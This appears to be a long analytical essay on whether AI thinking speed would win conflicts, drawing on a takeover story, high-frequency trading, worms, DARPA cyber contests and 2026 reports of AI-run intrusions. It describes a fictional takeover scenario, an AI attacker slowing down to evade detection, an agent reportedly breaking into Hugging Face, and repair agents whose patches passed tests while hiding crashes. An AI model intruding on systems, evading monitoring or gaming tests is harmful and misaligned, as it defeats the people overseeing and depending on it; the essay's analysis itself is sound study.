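Some problems contain everything needed to solve them. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The result is an algebraic relative of the famous P ≠ NP problem and had been open since the late 1970s. It means that no method using a reasonable number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a quantity obtained from a square grid of numbers. (A reasonable number here is one that grows no faster than some fixed power of the grid's size.)

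Nearly fifty years of human effort had not produced a proof. Finding one didn't require anyone to run an experiment or wait for a delivery. Lean, a program that checks proofs, could verify each step, so an AI system working on such a problem can quickly find out whether an idea has failed. But we can't tell from the proofs how much of the success came from speed rather than better ideas or many parallel attempts.

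*The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* asks what kinds of work would benefit from a room in a Japanese cartoon where two people live through a year while one day passes outside. Programmers could take their code into the room and come out a day later with a year of improvements. An investment firm could send in analysts with a copy of all its market data. But a medical researcher could not run a trial there, and even a review of published trials might stall, because the papers often omit a number that only their authors can supply.

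Brain emulations would avoid many of the room's drawbacks. They don't age, they can send messages while they work, and they can turn to another task while waiting for a reply. At 10,000 times human speed, an hour's wait would last nearly 14 months for an emulation, so it would need plenty of other tasks or have to slow itself down.

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) gives an extreme example of how much such a mind could learn about the world without going out to look. In a world where one person in a thousand has Einstein's ability, the stars begin to flicker, one each second, either bright or dim. The flickering stops after six weeks and about four million bits. Over the following years, scientists work out that the bits form a picture of a universe with five dimensions. More pictures arrive at ten-year intervals, and by the third, people have a good theory of how things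 move in that universe.

Humans eventually realise that they are living in a simulation whose alien builders are slow and not very bright. When the aliens allow them to reply, the humans learn the aliens' psychology, break into their computer network, and trick one of them into mixing vials whose contents assemble into tiny machines. This takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans.

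Yudkowsky argues that people get very little out of the data they have. He grants that there is a limit, since one bit of evidence cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, but he thinks humans have come nowhere near it. He writes that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

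Kevin Kelly, a founder of the magazine *Wired*, attacked this way of thinking in *Thinkism* (2008). He was answering a scenario, much like the end of Yudkowsky's story, in which an AI system solves protein folding in a few hours, orders proteins from laboratories by email and has advanced nanotechnology within days. Kelly uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that intelligence alone can solve such problems. He argues that nobody can discover why cells age by reading every paper and thinking about it, because the papers don't contain the answer. Physicists a thousand times smarter would still need a particle collider. Simulations can run faster than life, but someone has to check them against real cells, which grow at their own pace. He expects a superhuman AI to speed up science but sees no reason to predict instant discoveries.

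The story supports Kelly on one important point, that some questions need more data rather than more thought. After years of study by the best minds on Earth, two theories of the first picture remain, one involving five dimensions and the other a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change by fixed rules. People can choose between the theories only when the second picture arrives, within its first 128 bits. The same would apply to the apple, because near the Earth's surface general relativity differs from Newton's theory by roughly one part in a billion, far too little for a webcam to detect. A fast mind might well think of Einstein's theory, as Yudkowsky claims, but it would have no reason yet to believe it.

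The humans in the story also rely on the aliens' published physics and laboratories. The story assumes a speed advantage of about 60 billion times, which fits half a billion years of thought into three days. That is six million times the figure of 10,000 that Yudkowsky later derived with Soares. At 10,000 times human speed, three days would contain only 82 years of thought.

But Kelly was too dismissive of what thought can extract from existing data. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, which he had used as an example of a fantasy. It did so without new experiments, but it had learned from about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had spent decades measuring. A fast mind may therefore find an answer that everyone else has missed if the decisive data already exist. Otherwise, it can work out which experiment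 to run but still has to wait for the results.

### What a strategist could do with the time

A general's problem is usually a mixture of the two. With a month to think about the stories he heard on 14 May 1940, Flavigny might have worked out that thousands of German tanks could not be there. The first tank had crossed only that morning, and at one tank a minute a bridge carries about 600 in ten hours. This is the kind of inference Yudkowsky has in mind, and it could have steadied him. But however long he thought, he could not have known that two of Guderian's three divisions had just turned west without someone going to look.

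Extra thinking time does allow more preparation. Suppose a human staff needs 12 hours to write one plan. A machine working at 10,000 times human speed can write 10,000 plans in the same period. If the enemy's situation depends on separate yes-or-no questions, such as whether a bridge is standing or a reserve has moved, 13 questions give 8,192 combinations, and the machine can prepare a plan for each. A fourteenth question raises the total to 16,384, which is more than it can cover. In practice it could handle more questions, because many combinations call for the same plan and most are too unlikely to need one. When the reports come in, the machine only has to pick the right plan, much as the Corsair pilots did.

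More time also lets a planner compare more options, with diminishing returns, as in chess. Suppose the quality of possible plans follows a bell curve and the planner can judge each one accurately. On average, the best of ten plans will be about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical plan, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. A thousand times more work therefore makes the improvement about two and a half times larger. The larger improvement could easily decide a close battle, but it won't save a force that has no fuel. The planner's judgement also has to be sound, since a planner who compares 10,000 plans using a wrong map may well choose the one that depends most on the mistake.

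Thinking longer cannot reveal a choice the opponent has not yet made, because, unlike a hidden fact, it does not exist yet. If the enemy commander will toss a coin tomorrow to choose between two roads, nobody can predict the result today, however well they understand the commander. A defender who can guard only one road will be wrong half the time. More thought can still help the defender find a crossroads from which one reserve covers both roads, or a way to make one road so unattractive that the enemy has no real choice.

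A good poker player can win without knowing the hidden cards. In 2017 the program Libratus beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands by calculating a strategy that was hard to exploit whatever cards they held. Its edge on a single hand was small compared with the luck of the cards, so it needed thousands of hands to show a reliable advantage. A general with one reserve and one battle has far fewer chances for a better strategy to outweigh luck.

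## High-frequency trading and the value of acting first

A tiny advantage can add up over thousands of share trades, whereas a general with one battle has no such repetition. High-frequency trading firms use computer programs to buy and sell within small fractions of a second, and some of them make money mainly by acting before anyone else. The fastest programs react millions of times faster than people. Stock exchanges also keep precise records, so they are the best place to measure what a short reaction time is worth.

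### A race for an old price

An exchange keeps an order book for each share, which lists the offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. When a new order arrives, the exchange matches it with the best-priced offer on the other side. If several offers have the same price, the oldest goes first. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival.

Suppose a share is worth £10.00. A market maker, a firm that makes money by quoting prices to both buy and sell, offers to buy 1,000 shares at £9.99 and to sell 1,000 at £10.01. It earns a penny a share whenever an ordinary investor accepts either offer. Then the price of a contract on the whole stock market jumps in Chicago, and every fast firm in London can tell that the share is now worth £10.03. For a moment, the market maker is still offering to sell at £10.01.

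| Time after the signal | Message reaching the exchange | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | Firm A orders 1,000 shares at £10.01 | A gets the shares |
| 57 microseconds | The market maker cancels its offer | Too late to cancel |
| 62 microseconds | Firm B orders 1,000 shares at £10.01 | Nothing left to buy |

Firm A has gained 2p a share, or £20, at the market maker's expense. If the cancellation had arrived eight microseconds (millionths of a second) earlier, the market maker would have lost nothing. All three firms had the same information and drew the same conclusion from it. Economists call this latency arbitrage: profiting by reacting first to information that everyone can see.

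Even if every firm were equally fast, the market maker would still lose money in these races. If it is one of five equally fast firms in each race, it comes first only one time in five and loses an average of £16 a race, as much as it earns by trading 1,600 shares with ordinary investors. Market makers cover such losses by setting their buying and selling prices further apart, so all investors pay a little more.

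### What the London messages showed

*Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured these races on the London Stock Exchange. Ordinary market data leave out the losing orders, because a failed order never changes the order book. The Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, used its legal powers to obtain every message between traders and the exchange, including those for failed orders. The data included about 2.2 billion messages, covering the shares of 350 large companies over 43 trading days between August and October 2015.

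The economists counted a race when at least two traders went for the same share at the same price, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The messages also had to arrive too close together for the second to be a response to the first, which usually meant within about 200 microseconds. Two relevant messages would arrive that close together by chance only once or twice a day for a typical share in the FTSE 100, the index of the 100 largest companies. The economists found 537 races a day per share, or about one a minute.

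The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. For an average FTSE 100 share, races took up 0.043 seconds of the trading day, but about 22 per cent of the day's trading took place in them. Some margins were so small that random delays inside the exchange decided the result, and in about 4 per cent of races the winning message had arrived second. Six firms accounted for 82 per cent of the wins and 87 per cent of the losses.

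A typical race was worth about half a tick per share (a tick is the smallest possible price change), or around £2 in all. In about a fifth of races, the winner had lost money one second later, because the signal turned out to be wrong or other news moved the price. Altogether, the races on the exchange were worth about £132,000 a day, or 42p for every £10,000 of shares traded. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that eliminating latency arbitrage would cut investors' trading costs, measured by the gap between buying and selling prices, by 17 per cent.

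"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" estimates that races to trade first are worth roughly $5 billion a year worldwide, or between $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion depending on how strictly one defines a race. This figure is much less certain than the London ones because it assumes that other stock exchanges resemble London's. It also leaves out currencies, bonds and futures.

The London data are now eleven years old, but few researchers can get anything comparable. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of the American exchange CME, found separate transactions within a few microseconds of each other. The paper's leading explanation is races, but the exchange's public data omit the failed attempts that would confirm this.

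In London, speed was more useful for attack than for defence. About 90 per cent of races ended with a firm taking the old offer, and the rest with its owner cancelling in time. Even the six leading firms tried to cancel in only about 35 per cent of the races for their own offers. The economists' best guess is that by the time a firm works out that its price is wrong, it has usually heard that someone has accepted the offer.

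### Being faster than the next firm

In *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*, Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2017) compared 16 high-frequency firms that traded 25 large Swedish shares between 2010 and 2014. They estimated each firm's reaction time from how soon it placed an order of its own after another trader accepted one of its offers. Their estimates imply that a firm outside the five fastest took in about 11,000 kronor a day, and the fastest firm about 51,000. Once they accounted for a firm's speed rank, its reaction time in microseconds no longer had a clear effect on revenue.

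The fastest firms did not earn reliably more per krona traded. They made more money because they reached more opportunities, which suggests that they acted more often but with no better judgement. Baron and colleagues used two upgrades to the connections inside the Stockholm exchange's data centre to test whether being faster caused better results. Three firms moved up the speed ranking and four moved down, and those that moved up improved their results more than those that moved down. Seven firms are too few to prove much, but the result fits the rest of the evidence.

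When profit depends on being faster than rivals, a firm gains nothing if all firms speed up equally. In the Swedish market, the reaction time of the fastest firm fell from about 62 microseconds to about 10 over the five years, yet revenue remained just as concentrated in a few firms. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. Suppose two firms share £10 million of profit equally, and a faster connection costs £3 million. If only one firm buys it, that firm takes all the profit and keeps £7 million after the cost. If both buy it, they still split the profit and keep £2 million each. Each firm earns more by buying the connection whether or not the other does, so both buy it, and each ends up £3 million poorer than if neither had.

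Cryptocurrency traders seem to be going through the same thing. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) tracked a form of arbitrage that requires two trades in succession. On the exchange Binance, the gap between the two trades was mostly 70 to 80 milliseconds at first, and almost always under 10 later. Profit per attempt fell over the same period, probably because more traders were competing for the same opportunities.

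The fastest trading firms now differ very little in speed. According to Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025), about ten firms on its derivatives exchange, Eurex, responded within 43 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) of the fastest time its system allows. Light travels about 13 metres in that time. The exchange keeps the firms' cables equal in length to within 35 centimetres so that none has an unfair advantage.

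The human reaction time of about 0.2 seconds is nearly five million times as long as 43 nanoseconds, so humans can take part in these races only by building and adjusting the programs beforehand. Fast firms almost always win against slower traders. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) cites research on dark pools, which are private trading venues that take their prices from public exchanges. High-frequency firms were on the profitable side of 96 to 99 per cent of trades made there at out-of-date prices. But the potential profit from such trades was small, at about £4.2 million a year in British dark pools according to an earlier estimate.

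### The fastest programs think the least

The five-million-fold ratio compares reaction times and should not be read as a ratio of subjective thinking time. Taibi, Osterrieder and Schlamp explain in *Nanosecond Microstructure* that the fastest traders on Eurex use chips with circuits configured for one job. These chips can apply simple rules, such as checking whether a price or quantity has crossed a threshold, but cannot run complex algorithms. Firms that want to forecast prices use ordinary software, which takes microseconds. In Sweden, only about half the high-frequency firms reacted at close to the fastest speeds, and the others may have been analysing more information.

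Some firms begin to act before they have finished observing. News of a trade on Eurex takes up to 100 nanoseconds to arrive in full. A firm can start sending an order when the first bit arrives, read the rest while the order is on its way out, and redirect the order to a dead address if the news is uninteresting. Traders call this speculative triggering. In Boyd's terms, the firm's engineers have done nearly all the orientation in advance, as other people had for the Corsair pilots, and more computation at the moment of action would only make the program late.

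### The exchange decides what speed is worth

Latency arbitrage exists because exchanges handle messages one at a time and reward whoever comes first. An exchange could reduce or remove this advantage by slightly delaying certain orders, or by collecting orders and matching them together at intervals. It can also sell the advantage. *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (Capponi and Zhu, 2025) studied this on Arbitrum, a cryptocurrency transaction network. Random network delays made it hard to arrive first by being quick, so traders had been sending many copies of the same order, hoping one would arrive first.

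Arbitrum began to auction a 200-millisecond head start over everyone else, one minute at a time. Compared with similar networks, duplicate orders then fell and Arbitrum's revenue rose. Traders without the head start failed more often. Acting first was still valuable, but a firm with a slower program could now do it by paying more, because 200 milliseconds is far more time than a firm could save by buying better equipment.

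A dispute on Eurex shows how much money can depend on the details of such rules. The trading firm Mosaic Finance says that competitors gained 3.2 nanoseconds by flooding the exchange with malformed fragments of messages. Celent's *Déjà Queue* reports Mosaic's claim that this has diverted €75 million to €100 million a year since 2022 from firms that follow the rules. In Global Trading's *Eurex denies getting swamped by "corrupted" messages as HFT dispute escalates*, the exchange denies that this is happening. From 20 April 2026, it nevertheless changed how it counts messages towards its limits. Traders quoted in Global Trading's *Eurex's frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say* believe this ends the technique. If they are right, changing one contract clause removed an advantage that some firms had spent years building.

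### Losing without confusion

The firms that lose these races are outpaced but show no sign of command paralysis. A loser receives an error message and can enter the next race about a minute later on the same terms. The three most successful firms in London won about 55 per cent of races and were the first losers in an even larger share. Slower firms supplied 58 per cent of the offers that others took in races. They kept making offers because they earned a little on their other trades and could treat the occasional loss of £2 as a cost of doing business.

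Repeated losses can still ruin a firm. Mosaic was close to insolvency, but it had a detailed theory of how its rivals were beating it and went to court. At Sedan, each late French order left the army less able to carry out the next one. On an exchange, losses mostly don't compound in this way, because winning one race doesn't let a firm block its rival's next message.

### Does this count against the argument about AI?

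Aquilina and colleagues, in a 2020 version of their study, cite some estimates that high-frequency firms handle more than half of all trading. These firms influence the wider economy but have not taken control of it. International Banker's *Could High-Frequency Trading Slow Down the Real Economy?* (2026) reports evidence that their trading affects what other companies pay to raise money and how much those companies invest, though not uniformly.

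High-frequency trading counts against the idea that enough speed wins any conflict. A program that reacts millions of times faster than people wins a couple of pounds per race, and a larger lead would not increase the size of the outdated offer it takes. A firm that won every race in London in 2015 would have made about £132,000 a day whether it won by a microsecond or an hour. Acting first is worth a lot only when there is something valuable to take and the loser cannot get it back.

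High-frequency trading offers only limited evidence about an AI system with general abilities. A chip that compares a price with a threshold cannot look for a bigger opportunity than the one its engineers chose. Its owners can use the profits to buy a company or persuade a minister, but the chip cannot. The AI-risk argument concerns a mind that could apply its speed to any problem, including which contests are worth entering.

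Competition also restrains the trading firms. About ten of them are within 43 nanoseconds of the limit, so none can get far ahead, and each has to spend heavily to keep its position. Competition would restrain AI systems in the same way only if several had similar abilities and did not cooperate against everyone else. One system far ahead of the rest would be more like a high-frequency firm in a dark pool full of slow traders, but with much more at stake.

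Finally, the trading programs have owners who must obey the law, although regulators can't enforce it at the speed of individual races. Aquilina and colleagues needed about three years to go from the raw messages to a first draft, and the races they studied had lasted less than two seconds in total for an average FTSE 100 share. Regulators can work this slowly because the firms are still there three years later, with names, bank accounts and permission to trade that they want to keep. An AI system that nobody controlled might have none of these to lose.

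## Attack and repair in software at machine speed

Losing a trading race costs a few pounds, but an attack on software can take away the victims' control of their own computers. The speed argument also fits software better than any other field, because nothing heavy has to move. One program can find and exploit a weakness while another writes the repair.

### The Slammer worm

Just before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003, the Slammer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help, began to spread among computers running Microsoft's database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives an early doubling time of 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one infected machine becomes about 130 in a minute and about 18,000 in two.

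*Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), by the same researchers, describes the rest of the outbreak. After about three minutes, the worm's own traffic had clogged so many networks that its growth slowed. It still reached more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and infected at least 75,000 in total. The Code Red worm of 2001 had taken 37 minutes to double its infections, about 260 times as long as Slammer.

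People responded quickly by ordinary standards, and within an hour many sites were blocking the worm's traffic. The traffic was simple to block because it was easy to recognise and hardly any legitimate program used the same channel. The filters reduced the load on networks but protected almost no machines, because the first ones went up long after the worm had infected nearly every machine it could. Moore and colleagues add that if Slammer had stopped sending traffic after ten minutes, people would probably have needed hours or days just to identify the attack.

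Slammer's traffic alone led to cancelled flights and broken cash machines, and disrupted an emergency call centre in Washington state, although the worm carried no instructions to destroy anything. The network administrators understood the problem and chose the right remedy, so they were not confused in Boyd's sense, but they could not apply the remedy within ten minutes.

Slammer succeeded through an extreme action rate with no subjective thinking time, much like the trading chips that compare a price with a threshold. The worm was 376 bytes long, and its author had made two programming mistakes that kept many copies from reaching large parts of the internet. It had no way to detect or correct these mistakes.

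It also succeeded only where administrators had not patched the flaw. A researcher had found the flaw in July 2002, and Microsoft had released a fix about six months before the outbreak. An administrator who installed the fix at any time in those six months was safe.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA tested whether machines could find and repair such flaws without people in its Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended on 4 August 2016 with a contest between seven autonomous systems for nearly $4 million in prizes. DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) reports that 5,000 people watched it in Las Vegas. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, the official archive, gives start and end times a little over nine hours apart. The systems played 96 rounds in that time, so rounds averaged less than six minutes.

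Each system had to keep the same set of programs running, usually 15 at a time, all with hidden flaws. Some recreated notable past bugs and worms, according to Dark Reading's *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest*. A system could replace its own programs with repaired versions. It could also write an exploit, a working demonstration that takes advantage of a flaw, and use it against the other six systems.

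The security researcher fuzyll (2016), in *The Only Winning Move*, worked out the scoring from DARPA's documents and the raw results. For each program in each round, a system earned

100 × availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and measured whether the program still worked properly without using too many resources. Security was 2 if no opponent successfully exploited the program and 1 if any did. Evaluation ran from 1 to 2, depending on how many opponents the system's own exploit worked against. A perfect score was 400 points. A system that did nothing would earn 200 points if no opponent exploited its program and 100 if any did.

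Because the terms of the score were multiplied together, a perfectly secure program that had stopped working earned nothing. A repair could slow a program or break one of its functions, and the rules took a program out of service for a round whenever its owner replaced it. This is probably why Mechanical Phish, a system from the University of California at Santa Barbara, scored only 850 in the third round, when doing nothing would have earned 2,600.

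Suppose a repaired program has an availability of 0.9, and compare the points from defence alone over ten rounds.

| Choice | An opponent has an exploit | Nobody has one |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the program alone | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Replace it in the first round | 1,620 | 1,620 |

The repair gains 620 points if an attack is coming and loses 380 if it isn't, so it is worth making only if the chance of an attack is above 38 per cent. The scores that fuzyll calculated imply that in the actual contest some system had a successful exploit in only about 18 per cent of cases, counting each program in each round as one case. A system that repaired everything immediately with patches like these would have done worse than one that waited.

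The winner, Mayhem, came from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure. The company's *Mayhem Moves To Production With The Department Of Defense* lists strategy as a third component of the system, alongside discovery and patching. In its *Open Source Security Podcast EP. 151*, team leader David Brumley describes deciding when to deploy a patch as a separate task from making one.

| System | Final score |
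|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 |
| Xandra | 262,036 |
| A system that did nothing (calculated) | 258,500 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 |
| Galactica | 247,534 |
| Jima | 246,437 |
| Crspy | 236,248 |

A system that did nothing would have taken third place and $750,000. As fuzyll notes, this calculation assumes the organisers' scoring was correct, and it may overstate the idle system's score, because some exploits that failed against repaired programs would have worked against unrepaired ones. But five of the seven systems finished thousands of points below that score, so at least some of their quick action probably hurt them.

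Mayhem itself did nothing for much of the contest. It began to take too long to receive data, and Computerworld reports that it was out of action for most of the last 30 rounds. For 24 consecutive rounds near the end, it scored exactly what an idle system would have. It won because of its start, which put it about 11,700 points ahead of where an idle system would have been after 30 rounds. After another 66 rounds, it was still about 11,500 points ahead.

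Xandra, in second place, kept working while Mayhem was idle, but in the last 25 rounds it reduced Mayhem's lead only from about 10,000 points to 8,000. Mayhem stayed ahead despite two hours of inaction, which ought to be ruinous in a contest between decision loops. It survived partly because each round offered a limited number of points, and partly because its opponents seldom had an exploit to use against it.

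The prize included an invitation to play against people. DARPA (2016) announced that Mayhem would be the first machine to enter the annual hacking tournament at DEF CON, a security conference held in the same week. The tournament's organisers adopted the Cyber Grand Challenge's format so that Mayhem could take part. Communications of the ACM reports that Mayhem finished last of 15, though it was at times ahead of some human teams. Mayhem needed no rest, but the human teams knew far more about where flaws were likely to be.

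The 2016 systems followed policies that their makers had fixed beforehand, and none had a language model, so the DEF CON result doesn't show what machines can do today. The scoring arithmetic is still relevant, because whether to install a repair at once still depends on how likely an attack is and how much the repair might break.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's second competition, the AI Cyber Challenge, ended in August 2025. Seven systems built around language models tried to find and repair flaws in real open-source software, which hospitals and other critical services depend on. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in it. Together the systems found 54 (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinal a year earlier they had found 37 per cent and patched 25 per cent.

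The systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch, and DARPA puts the cost at about $152 per task. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the slides from the final, counts proving that a flaw exists and patching it as separate tasks, so $152 is not the cost of a complete repair. The seven teams spent about $359,000 in total, or roughly $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they fixed. That figure overstates the cost of a repair because the teams duplicated one another's work and also found real flaws.

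Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the competition's records and code. The systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. An immediate submission earned full points and one at the last minute earned half, so speed could at most double a score. A patch was worth three times as many points as a proof of the flaw, and systems lost points for making too many incorrect submissions.

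Reliability again mattered more than the organisers or teams had expected. The systems from Trail of Bits and Theori stopped working partway through but still finished second and third. A single basic technique could find about half of the planted flaws. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that just applied such techniques reliably would have ranked in the top three. The winner, Team Atlanta, gained much of its lead in the later stages, when other systems had stalled.

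Repairs were harder to check than to write. To see how difficult the planted flaws were, the researchers gave them to two ordinary repair agents. The first agent's patches for 53 flaws passed every automatic test, but human reviewers found that it had properly fixed only 33. For the second agent, the figures were 57 and 31. Some patches hid a crash without removing its cause. One left the wrong colours along the edges of images, and another introduced a memory leak. The agents' work cost $341 in model fees, and checking it took two person-weeks.

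Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and current models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But better models would not remove the other delays. A system has to rebuild the program to test a repair, and rebuilding Wireshark, a network-analysis program of 4.9 million lines, took most of the half-hour that Team Atlanta allowed for each flaw.

The challenge showed that machines can repair real software in under an hour, but unlike in its predecessor, nobody was trying to exploit the flaws while the systems fixed them. Nobody had to install the patches in a working hospital, either. The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems patched 12. Widely used software evidently still contains many flaws that attackers or defenders could use a machine to find in six days.

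### Intrusions run by AI

By late 2026 attackers were using such machines too. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described what its analysts believe was the first cyberattack that AI ran without human direction at any stage. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the hackers' system watched for newly published fixes and tried to attack before users installed them. Its victims appear to have included French media, entertainment and education websites.

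Google had reported an earlier stage of the same development in September. Attackers broke into an organisation's cloud computers and used AI agents to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of passwords and other credentials. The campaign took less than six hours, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. A person still instructed the agents, but the agents fixed problems as they arose.

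*Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) also describes several campaigns in which autonomous agents used standard tools and left recognisable traces. Switzerland has confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents (The Hacker News, *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*, 2026). Four succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, although Otto writes that it did not appear to be aiming at specific targets.

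These reports need careful reading. Google announced its findings alongside *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which promotes Google's AI defence product, and Dekel and Fakterman work for a security company. Investigators also see only the attacks that someone notices. Google says the automated tools gave up stealth for speed and left obvious traces, but a quieter AI-run attack would be less likely to be reported.

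Much of what the machines produce is also useless. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, fixed two flaws. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, most of which did not work and probably came from AI. The successful attacks have nevertheless increased. Google counted 22 zero-days in use in August 2026, compared with 11 a month earlier in the year and an average of eight a month in 2025. (A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about it.)

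### How fast attackers were already moving

Attackers had become much faster before AI ran whole intrusions. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. Often one criminal group breaks in and another carries out the theft or extortion. The median time between the break-in and the hand-over to the second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

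The criminals achieved that 1,300-fold improvement by preparing in advance, as the trading firms and the Corsair pilots did, rather than by thinking 1,300 times faster. The first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so everything is ready when the second group arrives.

Breakout time is how long intruders take to get from the first computer they break into to another on the same network. CrowdStrike (2026) reports an average of 29 minutes for criminal groups in 2025, with a fastest case of 27 seconds. The average a year earlier was about 48 minutes. In one intrusion, the attackers began copying data within four minutes of getting in (Salivio, 2026, *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike*).

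CrowdStrike attributes much of this acceleration to AI. Kutscher does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, because most successful intrusions still came from basic human and organisational failures. Kutscher is probably closer to the truth about 2025, since so much of the gain in speed came from better organisation among criminals. The November 2026 attack suggests that this may not hold for 2026.

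Attackers have also become faster than software makers. In 2018, they first exploited a flaw an average of 63 days after its fix was released, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. In 2025, the average was about seven days before the fix. A few flaws exploited months before their fixes can lower the average considerably, so it doesn't mean that every fix arrives a week late. But even a defender who installs every fix immediately will sometimes be too late.

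Installing a fix promptly still helps against anyone who attacks later. When Microsoft repaired a serious flaw in its SharePoint software in July 2025, at least two groups had already exploited it. Three more exploited it afterwards, but they could succeed only against organisations that had not yet installed the fix.

Organisations remain slow to fix software flaws. Attackers particularly like flaws in devices at the edge of company networks. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organisations had fully fixed only about 54 per cent of the edge-device flaws it examined over the year, and took a median of 32 days to do so.

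| Event | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Break-in to hand-over between criminal groups, 2025 | 22 seconds |
| First computer to another on the same network, 2025 | 29 minutes |
| AI Cyber Challenge systems submitting a patch, 2025 | 45 minutes |
| AI agents planning, building and running a campaign, 2026 | under 6 hours |
| Break-in to discovery, all intrusions, 2025 | 14 days |
| Installing fixes for edge devices | 32 days |
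| Break-in to discovery, espionage, 2025 | 122 days |

### What stays slow for the attacker

An attacker first has to get into a system, and this can depend on people. In 11 per cent of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the attackers got in by deceiving somebody over the telephone. A machine can hold many such calls at once, but each lasts as long as an ordinary conversation, and the victim has to be at work. Faster thinking should help most with exploits, which accounted for 32 per cent and need no conversation.

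Once inside an unfamiliar network, an attacker has to find out which computers hold anything valuable and who has permission to use them. The attacker can't work this out by thought alone, and has to look around and wait for computers to respond. Looking around quickly also makes an intruder easier to notice. A program thinking at 10,000 times human speed could plan its next step in milliseconds, but if it took thousands of steps a minute, it might set off the network's alarms.

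This gives some attackers a reason to act slowly. Spies, unlike criminals who want a ransom, mind if the victim finds out within the hour. Mandiant's espionage cases went undiscovered for a median of 122 days. Some intruders stayed for nearly 400 days, by which time organisations that keep records for 90 days could no longer tell how they had got in. An AI system trying to avoid attention might benefit more from extra subjective thinking time than from a high action rate.

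### What stays slow for the defender

Defenders have to notice an intrusion before they can respond, and the median intrusion in 2025 went undiscovered for 14 days, up from 11 the year before, even though organisations were more often the first to find the evidence. A program that watches the network can raise an alarm within seconds and, if its owner allows this, cut off a suspicious machine. But someone usually has to decide whether the alarm is real, and the 29-minute average leaves little time to do so.

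Writing the patch is no longer the longest step in fixing a flaw, at least for flaws of the kind in the AI Cyber Challenge. If a machine takes 45 minutes to write a patch and an organisation takes 32 days to install it, writing the patch instantly would shorten the process by about 0.1 per cent, while halving the installation time would save 16 days.

Some of the delay is due to neglect, but some of it is sensible. An organisation has to find out which of its computers run the faulty software and check that the new version works with everything else. It may then have to wait for a time when it can restart them. As in the 2016 contest, a bad repair can do more damage than leaving a flaw that nobody attacks. However, attacks on known flaws are now more likely and arrive sooner. Waiting would have earned third place in Las Vegas, but it would be a poor policy against attackers who react to a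 fix within days.

### Whether speed favours attack or defence

Mistakes harm an attacker much less than a defender. If hundreds of exploits for PHP failed and one worked, the attacker would lose little more than computer time. A defender who installed hundreds of equally unreliable patches would have no working systems left. So an attacker can use a fast but unreliable machine at full speed, while a defender using the same machine has to slow down to test its patches.

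Attackers can also reuse what they win, which trading firms mostly cannot. The campaign that took less than six hours ran on computers the attackers had already broken into. Mandiant has seen intruders run AI systems on hijacked cloud computers at the victim's expense. An AI system that could do this for itself would gain more thinking capacity with each success, and the defender's losses would compound, as the French army's did at Sedan.

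The defender's main advantage comes before release, when a company can search its own code for flaws that no attacker can exploit yet. Any flaw it removes then is gone for every customer, with no fix to install. In 30 days, a company using a machine that works at 10,000 times human speed can do about 820 years' worth of human searching. If attackers have the same machine but get the software only on release day, most of the flaws they could find quickly should already be gone.

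The same arithmetic works against a defender after a fix is published. If an organisation takes 32 days to install it, the attacker's machine has almost 880 years of subjective thinking time to turn the fix into an exploit. Faster thinking makes any head start more valuable, so it helps the makers of new software, who start ahead of attackers, and hurts anyone still running old software.

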